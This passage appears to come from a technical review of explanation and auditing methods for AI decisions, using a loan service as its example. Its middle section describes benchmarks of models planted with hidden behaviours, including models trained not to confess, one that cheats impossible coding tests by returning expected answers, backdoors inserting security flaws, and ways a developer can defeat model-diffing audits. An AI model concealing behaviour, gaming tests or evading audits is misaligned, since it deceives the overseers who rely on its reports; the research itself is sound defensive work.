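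The 14 rules reduce to a single rule that predicts "not low" if the path has few segments, unless the descent rate is low and the heading barely changes. The number of segments is also the denominator of the fraction that defines the label, so it may be important partly because of how the researchers defined a good descent. The system uses only the best-fitting fuzzy set for each feature, so "few segments" means fewer than 238, and the degrees of truth have no further effect on the prediction.

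*Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) builds fuzzy rules into a tree-based model that predicts the health risks of pregnant women. Twelve rules based on obstetric guidelines produce a risk score, which the model uses as one of its eight inputs. The user sees both the rules and the SHAP values. *FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026) gives the example of a 42-year-old with high blood pressure and high blood sugar, for whom the display includes the rule "High BP AND High Blood Sugar -> HIGH RISK".

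Such a rule explains the fuzzy score, but the tree-based model makes the prediction, which could differ from the rule's conclusion. The SHAP values are also hard to interpret, because blood pressure is an input and also affects the fuzzy score, so its influence is split between two inputs. The most influential input overall was access to healthcare, a synthetic regional score that the researchers had added to the data.

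Fourteen clinicians in Bangladesh each compared three displays for three cases. They preferred the combined display in 30 of 42 choices (71.4%), but for the high-risk case, eight chose the combined display and six chose SHAP alone. They may have preferred the combined display because it also included the patient's clinical measurements, which they named among its most useful parts. They rated the clarity of the explanations at about 3 out of 5 and said they would trust them in 54.8% of cases. Like the CiTIUS questionnaires, these answers measure approval of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

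The tool's reported accuracy of 88.67% is also uncertain. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings in what appears to be the same set of 1,014 records. If copies of a record were in both the training and test data, the model could have scored well by memorising them.

### Language models that narrate attributions

A list of SHAP values means little to most loan applicants, so some developers have a language model turn attributions into prose. The prose may misrepresent the attributions, which may themselves misrepresent the model being explained. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that the language model may reverse the sign of a SHAP value that seems counterintuitive, or mention a protected attribute that the explained model never used. With the sign reversed, a letter could tell an applicant that a large income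 counted in their favour when it had counted against them.

An auditor can check a narrative explanation against the attributions it describes almost automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a language model to extract three facts about each factor in the narrative: its rank, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and the model that wrote the narrative then revises it. In the best setup, this cut the number of narratives with errors from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100.

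The same checker supplied the feedback and the final count, so the narratives may have improved partly by becoming easier for the checker to parse. The checker also flagged some correct texts as wrong. To reduce these errors, He and Martens had five language models extract the facts and took a majority vote, which helped for four of the five narrators. The check doesn't cover everything a reader might take from the text. For example, it counts a value as correct if the narrative says "many absences" without giving a number.

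*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that applies narration to analyses of a language model. ELIA analyses OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, using attributions, circuit tracing and a comparison of the model's activations with those for known types of task. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes the results and then lists the factual claims in its own description. A program checks the numerical claims against the data, and Qwen judges whether the more abstract ones are plausible.

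ELIA verified 181 of 204 claims about attributions and between 96% and 98% of claims about circuits. But verification can mean very little. In one example, OLMo completed a sentence about the capital of France, and according to the description, the word "of" helped ensure that the model correctly answered "Paris". ELIA marked this causal claim as verified because the word's average attribution was above a threshold. It also accepted a statement about the early layers partly because it matched a general principle about what early layers do. A plausible but false explanation of a loan decision could pass in the same way.

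Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA on 18 computer science students, and even the novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly. The study had no comparison group without the narration, so the high scores may be due to easy questions.

In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) use a language model to describe SHAP and LIME results for electrical faults and building energy use. They report near-perfect fidelity, 1.00 for the faults and 0.998 for the buildings, but this score measures only whether the SHAP values add up to the output of the model being explained, which exact Shapley values do by definition. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a similar system for medicine, acknowledges that SHAP's perfect score on such a measure follows from its axioms. Nanduri and colleagues report no check of the text that the language model writes.

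The stability score is more informative, because the SHAP values could have scored badly on it. It measures how much the values change when the input changes slightly, with 1 meaning no change. It was 0.998 for the faults but 0.719 for the buildings. A confidently worded paragraph about a building's energy use could therefore be based on SHAP values that would have been noticeably different for an almost identical building.

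Good prose may even make such problems harder to notice. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models as stand-ins for human readers and gave them written explanations of SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not make the models more accurate on any of five tasks, but did make them more confident. A control suggested that any added text would have had the same effect. The explanations also seemed to make the models worse at spotting unreliable forecasts based on abnormal inputs. Human readers may react differently.

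### When agreement between methods is evidence

Suppose an attribution method flags the postcode in 80% of audits where a service uses it and 20% of audits where it doesn't. If an auditor initially thinks the service is 50% likely to use the postcode, one flag should raise that probability to 80%. A flag from a second, equally good method with independent errors raises it to 94%. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 80%.

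Some methods agree because they do the same calculation. For a linear model with the same baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients both reduce to:

score of *i* = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the model's weight for input *i*, and *x*′ᵢ is the baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared attributions with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model. In the part that used a linear model, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method gave identical results. Their correlation with the measured effects was 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. The direction result was no better than chance, while the linear model's plain weights reached 0.41.

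Two methods can also agree because one uses the other's result, as with the flight rules and the SHAP values. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a less obvious case. Investigators sometimes train a probe to check whether a model's activations match its stated reason. If they read the activations after the model has written "the debts are too high", the probe may only recover the word "debts" from the text. Reading them before the model writes its explanation avoids this problem, but the activations may not yet contain a clear reason.

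Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5. Such disagreement is not always a conflict, because many attribution methods measure different things, as Shapley values and leave-one-out scores do. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that two methods explain the same output and divide the input in the same way. The auditor should then compare their value functions and baselines, and measure how much of the difference comes from approximation, before treating any remaining difference as a real conflict.

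Tests of faithfulness can conflict too. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations for one set of questions, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that some of these conflicts arise because the tests don't specify what an explanation claims. For example, "The postcode mattered" could mean that the model's calculation used the postcode, or that another postcode would have changed the decision. An auditor should decide which claim to check before choosing a test.

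The most useful combinations pair methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. For example, an auditor could run RuleSHAP on past applications and find a rule suggesting that a lender's service refuses low earners in certain postcodes. The auditor could then take new applications from low earners, change only the postcode and see whether the decisions change. A correlation between postcode and debt could produce a false rule in the first step, but it couldn't affect the second, because both versions of each application list the same debts. If a language model grades the replies in both steps, a bias in its grading could affect both results. The auditor would avoid this by counting approvals and refusals in the second step instead.

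## Testing explanation methods on models with planted behaviour

An auditor who suspects that a loan service refuses low earners in certain postcodes can confirm it by changing the postcodes in applications. But if an explanation method finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the method missed something. Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary language model has learned, so auditors can't count the behaviours a method misses.

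Researchers can count the behaviours an audit misses if they plant those behaviours themselves. They train a model to follow a rule or have a quirk, confirm that it does, and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. Safety researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this on a large scale. Pando plants decision rules that use named fields, much like those on a loan form, while AuditBench plants behaviours and gives the auditor no list of factors to check.

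### Pando: recovering a rule over ten fields

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to make yes-or-no decisions. The copies decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request breaks a safety policy. Each case has ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price.

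Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree. A tree of depth 1 tests a single field, as in "if the car is used, say yes", while a tree of depth 4 tests four fields before each answer. The researchers kept only copies that gave the right answer in more than 95% of new cases, so the planted tree closely describes what each remaining copy does.

Pando also controls what the models reveal about their rules. If an auditor can learn a model's rule by asking, an auditor who also uses a sparse autoencoder may succeed without any help from it. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to give a true reason after each answer, a third to give no reason and a third to give a false one. The false reasons came from a second tree that used entirely different fields.

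The paper proves a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the example answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most:

√( ½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

Here *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* to someone who already knows the rest. If the tool only repeats information already in the explanation, *I* is zero and accuracy can't improve. If *I* is 0.02, accuracy can improve by at most 10 percentage points.

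In each audit, GPT-5.1 received the audited model's answers to ten random cases and one tool's output on the same cases. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's answers matched the audited model's. The averages have a margin of error of about two points.

| Information added to the ten answers | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
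|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The researchers got a stated reason by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. This method worked best of all when the model had learned to give true reasons, but did slightly worse than the answers alone when the reasons were false.

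Relevance patching, which computes scores from modified gradients, was the best tool when the models gave no reasons or false ones. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not help in any of the three conditions.

Even gradients may help partly by making up for a weakness in GPT-5.1. The researchers wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten answers and takes a vote among them. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1% on models without reasons and 78.5% on those with false reasons, almost level with relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was built to consider only trees, and GPT-5.1 was not told that the rule was a tree.

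Relevance patching had a clearer lead in identifying the fields that the rule used. On models trained without reasons, it scored 78.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, compared with 68.0 for the voting program and 61.6 for the ten answers alone. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether the postcode matters would care more about these scores than the accuracy of the whole rule.

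### What the tools respond to

Zhong and colleagues also investigated why most of the tools failed. Each tool gives every field a score, and the scores vary between fields and models. They measured how much of this variation depends on which field it is, on the field's value, and on whether the planted rule uses the field. An auditor needs scores that depend on the last of these. The table covers the two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models.

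| Method | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring distinctive ones | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives some fields high scores in nearly every model, whether or not the rule uses them. Autoencoder features have a similar problem. One model's rule was to say yes if the car was used, and its most active features included some for BMWs and for vehicle safety. The text described a BMW, so those features were active even though the brand had no effect on the decision. Features for the car's condition were also among the most active, but nothing marked them as the ones that affected the decision.

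Relevance patching can be imprecise in a single case too. For the same car, it scored the condition 7.85 and the irrelevant price 6.82. The auditor also saw each field's average over the ten cases, which should be more reliable.

The test suits gradients in one respect, because each field occupies its own words in the text and the tool can add up the scores of those words. This would not work for a factor like the tone of a loan request, which is not confined to particular words. The autoencoders and transcoders were also at a disadvantage, since other researchers had trained them on the original Gemma rather than on the copies. Mixing general text into the copies' training might have kept them closer to the original, but it did not make these tools more useful.

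Presenting the results to the auditor in a better way doesn't seem to be enough. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations. The best beat relevance patching by only one or two points, and the agent found no new source of information about the rules.

### Why accuracy falls on the deepest rules

On models without reasons, the accuracy of relevance patching falls from 96.6% for trees of depth 1 to 90.4% at depth 2, 70.9% at depth 3 and 60.8% at depth 4. Accuracy without any tool falls from 94.4% to 57.2% over the same range. Guessing would be right about half the time.

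Most of this decline comes from having only ten examples. A tree of depth 4 has 16 end points, each with its own answer. If all are equally likely, the chance that a new case belongs to an end point that none of the examples reached is:

(15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

So even an auditor who knew every field and cutoff in the tree would have to guess in about half of the cases, and would be correct about 74% of the time. Real auditors also have to work out the tree, which has 15 tests. At depth 4, the rules based on relevance patching included only 46% of the relevant fields, although 81% of the fields they included were relevant.

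An auditor of a live loan service can choose which examples to test, unlike the auditors in Pando. They can then change one field at a time, which is a much more direct way to find the fields that matter. The Pando researchers used this method to establish which fields mattered in their models. They replaced each field's value 10,000 times and counted the field as relevant if the model's answer changed in more than 1% of trials. This recovered the fields in the planted trees.

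Pando's results therefore apply mainly to auditors who can make few queries. With three examples, relevance patching outperformed using the answers alone by about ten points, and this lead shrank as the number of examples grew.

### AuditBench: finding an unknown behaviour

In Pando, the auditor knows that the answer is a rule over ten fields. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage. Its main benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

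Each behaviour was planted in four versions of the model. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. The researchers then trained all four not to confess, using one of two methods. One used only examples of replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

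The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
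| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts written by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Text completion has a model continue raw text without the chat format. This suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, and success on them reached 86.6% with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with KTO. The overall average was 58.0%, so the rate for models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%.

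Tools that use the model's internals helped on some of the easier targets. For models trained on documents without KTO, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with these tools. For models trained on conversations without KTO, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

Tools can help an investigator a lot, as they did with the document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that generate prompts.

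The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, oracles and logit lens because they covered a fixed set of 50 prompts. An investigator with a prompt generator could give it a hint and request new prompts during the audit.

### Why a tool's evidence may not help the investigator

A tool can produce good evidence of a behaviour without making the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that agents often don't use the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The prompt generators do this work automatically, which probably explains much of their success.

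Bad leads can also take time away from good ones. A model steered towards honesty often admits to faults it doesn't have, and the agent then investigates them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, and agents that read its results questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat-only agents, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

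Even with the right clue, an agent may not form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already knew about the cheating would see the connection immediately. A tool can therefore do well when researchers grade its output against the known answer and still be of little use in an audit.

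Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap.

Another limitation of AuditBench is that it does not penalise wrong guesses. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model insert security flaws into its work when it infers that it is part of a team of AI agents. They then had a language model audit samples of output from this model and from a clean one, ten times each. The auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on the tampered model, but also in nine of the ten on the clean one. It named the right trigger in nine runs on the tampered model and in none on the clean one.

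This test is small, with only one tampered model and one clean one. Even so, an auditor who uses a language model to look for hidden behaviour should run the same search on a model believed to be clean. A report that "something is hidden" means little if the search gives the same result for the clean model. A claim about a specific trigger is more useful because the auditor can test it.

### Reconciling the two benchmarks

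The best tool in Pando uses the model's gradients, while the best tool in AuditBench only sends the model prompts. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. An auditor in Pando has an answer to explain and ten fields that might explain it, so the auditor needs a score for each field. This task resembles the questions of dependence and rule for the loan service.

An investigator in AuditBench has to discover the planted behaviour, and has no output to explain until a prompt brings it out. Gradients can't supply that prompt, but a hundred varied prompts may well include one that works. AuditBench did not test gradient attribution, and Pando did not let its auditors choose their prompts, so the two benchmarks' results don't contradict each other. In both benchmarks, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens add little on average.

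### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who also has an earlier or clean version of the model can look for differences between the two. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* tests this with a game in which one team trains two similar models, one of them on data that contains a hidden harmful behaviour, and the other team has to identify the compromised one. For image networks, the second team always succeeded when it had hints and used methods based on adversarial attacks. Integrated gradients and the other methods had mixed results. For language models, the team needed hints about the kind of input that triggers the behaviour.

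Model diffing tries to describe what has changed, usually by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. A simple version, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduced, needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens:

Δ(token) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model

1. Run both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts.
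2. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, list the 100 tokens with the largest Δ.
3. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and read the most frequent ones.

The texts need not relate to the planted behaviour. Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs, but "chocolate" was still among the top tokens. At least a third of the beliefs had a related token on the list.

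A token such as "chocolate" gives the auditor a topic, but not the model's belief about it or the resulting behaviour. The researchers could also match the tokens against the list of beliefs. But in separate tests on models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, an AI agent was better at identifying the subject when it had the tokens, so tokens can help an investigator who doesn't know the answer.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents two other diffing methods and tests them on AuditBench. The first isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It brought large improvements on models trained on documents but almost none on models trained on conversations. The second amplifies differences in token scores and matched the first method's performance. It can also work without the base model, by comparing the model with a reference that has a safety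 prompt.

A developer who expects an audit can defeat some of these comparisons. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model and ran methods that compare weights, activations and outputs. The best method, which translates weight changes into tokens, put a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any method on ordinary backdoors, but failed when training had penalised the model for making the backdoor's words more likely in normal text. The weight-based methods still worked after this training, but they failed when the network's hidden units were reordered, which did not affect Diff Mining.

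Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so the methods had picked up signs of fine-tuning rather than of a backdoor. Without such controls, an auditor could mistake a lender's harmless fine-tuning for tampering.

A lender that rents its model can usually compare only the replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared how two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite replied to 1,000 real user prompts. One method used a language model to describe the differences directly, and the other ran the replies through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder. Both found that the newer version used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of replies with tables rose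 from 0.7% to 13.9%. The two methods were about equally accurate, though the language model's descriptions were less tied to particular symbols.

In another model, the researchers had planted the assumption that the user is female. Neither approach found it, and the replies to these prompts never stated it. Comparing replies is still a practical way to check whether a behaviour persists after a developer replaces a model, especially if the auditor sends both versions the same loan applications. But the comparison will miss any change that doesn't show up in those replies.

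*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small part of the suspect model on a fixed set of prompts and replies. In controlled tests, this exposed hidden behaviours without the trigger, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### Do the results apply to ordinary models?

How researchers plant a behaviour can matter more than which tool the auditor uses. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well interpretability methods performed varied greatly with how the model was trained. A method may therefore succeed on one set of planted models because of how those models were trained.

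One response is to make models with planted behaviour more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained medical models and found that measures of realism correlated with audit results. It recommends partly merging the trained weights with the original model's. The correlation doesn't establish that realism caused the differences in audit results, and developers could end up optimising for the measures rather than for realism.

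Another response is to study behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in replies to real prompts and investigates it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

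Researchers can also test explanation methods without planting a rule, by comparing predictions about an edit with its measured effect. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour under study. Claude did no better with access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, so the investigating model's weakness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

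The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This fits the finding from Pando that many tools reflect what a text is about more than what determines the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes making such tools clearly useful to AI investigators as an open challenge.

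The experiment allowed tools that read activations but not ones that change them, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from steering. It also tested prediction, whereas an auditor can simply make an edit and observe its effect. A full investigation with the automated system cost about one or two dollars.

### No tests of Shapley values or fuzzy rules

None of the 18 auditor variants in Pando or the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench uses Shapley values or fuzzy rules, and neither do the differential auditing and model diffing methods above. The closest evidence is Sovrano's test of RuleSHAP, where the planted triggers were instructions in the prompt. It is therefore unknown how well Shapley values or fuzzy rules recover a rule trained into a language model's weights.

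Pando's models are public, so researchers could test Shapley values and fuzzy rule learners on them. They would have to allow more queries, because Pando's auditors had only ten answers in total. Exact Shapley values for ten cases would take 10,240 queries, and a fuzzy rule learner would also need far more than ten examples. With thousands of queries, changing one field at a time would also identify most of the relevant fields, so a fair test would give every method the same number of queries.

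AuditBench would be a harder setting for both methods, because Shapley values need an output to divide and fuzzy rules need inputs that someone has already named and measured. An investigator who had that output and those inputs would already have found much of the behaviour hidden in AuditBench's models.

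## Auditing a live service: access, cost, law and readers

Unlike researchers who plant a behaviour in a model, an auditor of a commercial service usually does not have the model's weights and cannot rerun the same copy at will. The auditor works through an interface another company controls, pays for every call, and must report findings in a form that an applicant, a lender or a court can use.

### What an outside auditor can obtain

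The table shows who holds each kind of material and which methods depend on it.

| Material | Who has it | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of replies | Anyone who can send requests | Removal tests, counterfactual pairs, LIME, Shapley values, stated reasons |
| Token probabilities | Anyone, if the interface returns them | The same methods, with fewer calls |
| System prompt, retrieved documents and past decisions | The lender | Surrogates fitted to past decisions; exact repeats of a decision |
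| Weights, activations and gradients | The developer, or anyone for an open-weight model | Gradients, probes, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles |
| Training data | The developer, and the lender for its own fine-tuning data | Training-data attribution |

An auditor who can only send text and read the replies can still do much of the work, including running the prompt generators that did best in AuditBench. But an outsider can rarely submit thousands of invented applications to a lender, so the lender has to provide a test copy of the service. An auditor who instead rents the same model and writes a new system prompt is examining a different system. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, adding one instruction more than halved the gap between neighbourhoods for Llama 3.1 8B.

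Access to token probabilities is the hardest to predict. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the company's reasoning models have never returned them. According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 did return them with reasoning switched off, but not if the request also required a fixed reply format, which a loan service would probably use. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that requests to GPT-5.2 began to fail after working until a few days earlier. OpenAI's technical page *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" with no "off", so that model probably doesn't return token probabilities either.

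Podivin describes a similar problem with Google's Gemini in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that Gemini did not yet return token probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply may be out of date, and it doesn't cover Gemini's own interface. Forum threads are weak evidence about a company's policy, but an auditor can check whether a particular model returns token probabilities by sending one request.

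Developers of commercial models keep weights, activations and training data private, and they can withdraw even the limited forms of deeper access they offer. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so a new auditor can't fine-tune models there to look for hidden behaviours.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the European Union's AI Office to order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it. The office can also inspect premises, copy records, appoint independent auditors to help it, and fine companies that obstruct it. These powers cover only the systems that the law assigns to the office, which may not include a lender's service built on another company's model.

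A model's supplier can make explanations misleading, so an auditor should run independent tests rather than rely on explanations that the supplier provides.

### How long a finding holds

An auditor needs a stored copy of the original reply to establish what the service told an applicant on the day of the decision. Repeating the request can't establish this, because replies can vary at random.

The prompt can change while the model stays the same. The lender may edit its hidden system prompt, or someone may rewrite a page of the policy manual that the software retrieves, so the same loan application produces a different prompt. If the manual has changed, a log that contains only a link to it is of little use, because the link leads to the new text.

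The developer can also change which model a name refers to. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "gpt-5.6" as an alias that sends requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it will switch two other aliases, both ending in "latest", to newer models as they come out. A lender that uses an alias could therefore get a different model without changing anything itself.

A dated name, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", is safer. However, OpenAI gives the default version of GPT-6 Astra as "gpt-6-astra", with no date. An auditor can't tell from that name alone whether it always refers to the same model. Dated versions don't last indefinitely either. OpenAI plans to shut down the 17 March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat a finding about it.

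To make a finding repeatable for as long as the model exists, the auditor should log:

- the complete text sent to the model, including the system prompt, every retrieved document and the results of any tools
- the model's name and date, with any version identifier that the service returns
- the temperature, the reasoning setting, the length limit and the required reply format
- the time of each call and the full text of each reply, including errors and repeats
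- the replacement values for each altered field, and the program that turned replies into numbers.

The log will contain applicants' personal data, so it needs the same protection as the applications themselves.

An auditor can detect a silent update, which a log doesn't reveal, by resending a fixed set of test applications. Suppose the auditor sends the same 500 applications every month, and one month 70 change from approval to refusal and 30 from refusal to approval. Randomness in the model's outputs alone would tend to produce about equal numbers in both directions. McNemar's test gives (70 − 30)² / 100 = 16, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so something in the service has probably changed.

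An update that affects only a few kinds of applicant could still go unnoticed, so the auditor's monthly set should include the cases on which the original finding depends. If the finding was that postcode affects outcomes for low earners, the set needs pairs of low earners' applications that differ only in postcode.

### The price of auditing 1,000 decisions

Suppose the auditor wants to explain 1,000 loan decisions, each based on ten fields. Leave-one-out takes 11 calls per decision, or 11,000 in all. Exact Shapley values with a cache take 1,024 calls per decision, or 1,024,000. The total price is:

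price = decisions × calls per decision × replies per call × price of one reply

In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply has 200, including any reasoning, one Astra reply costs $0.01 for input and $0.01 for output. The table applies these prices to four methods.

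| Method | Calls | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, ten replies per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs, one field | 2,000 | $0.40 | $8 | $40 | $400 |
| Leave-one-out | 11,000 | $2.20 | $44 | $220 | $2,200 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 182,000 | $36 | $728 | $3,640 | $36,400 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024,000 | $205 | $4,096 | $20,480 | $204,800 |

The audit has to use the model behind the service, so the auditor can't choose the cheapest one. For the first two methods, the auditor's time will probably cost more than the calls.

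Long reasoning raises the cost of an audit most. If Astra generates 5,000 tokens per reply instead of 200, the price of one reply rises from $0.02 to $0.26. Leave-one-out then costs $2,860, and exact Shapley values cost about $266,000. Retrieved documents also add to the price. A 20,000-token policy manual adds $0.20 to each call, although OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for text it has recently stored from an earlier call.

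OpenAI halves the price of Astra for batch processing, which suits an audit because nobody is waiting for the replies. It charges 10% more to keep the data within a chosen region, which a lender may require.

The number of replies per call depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. In the earlier example, replacing the postcode lowered one applicant's probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.70. With ten replies, an estimate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the 0.10 drop. Reliably detecting a drop of this size takes about 290 replies for each version of the form. Leave-one-out for one applicant would need 3,190 replies and cost $64 on Astra. That is affordable for a single complaint, but covering all 1,000 applicants would cost $63,800.

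A claim about the lender as a whole needs far fewer replies. If every applicant had those same two probabilities, the auditor could send each of the 1,000 applications once with each postcode. The difference between the two refusal rates would have a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.10 would be easy to detect. These 2,000 calls cost $40, but they can't show which applicants the postcode harmed.

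Token probabilities would remove much of this expense when the model answers without reasoning first, because one call could then give the probability of refusal.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses of such systems. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use and to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it, here the lender) to interpret its output. A lender that builds its own service on a rented model may also count as the provider, and would then have to document a model it can't inspect.

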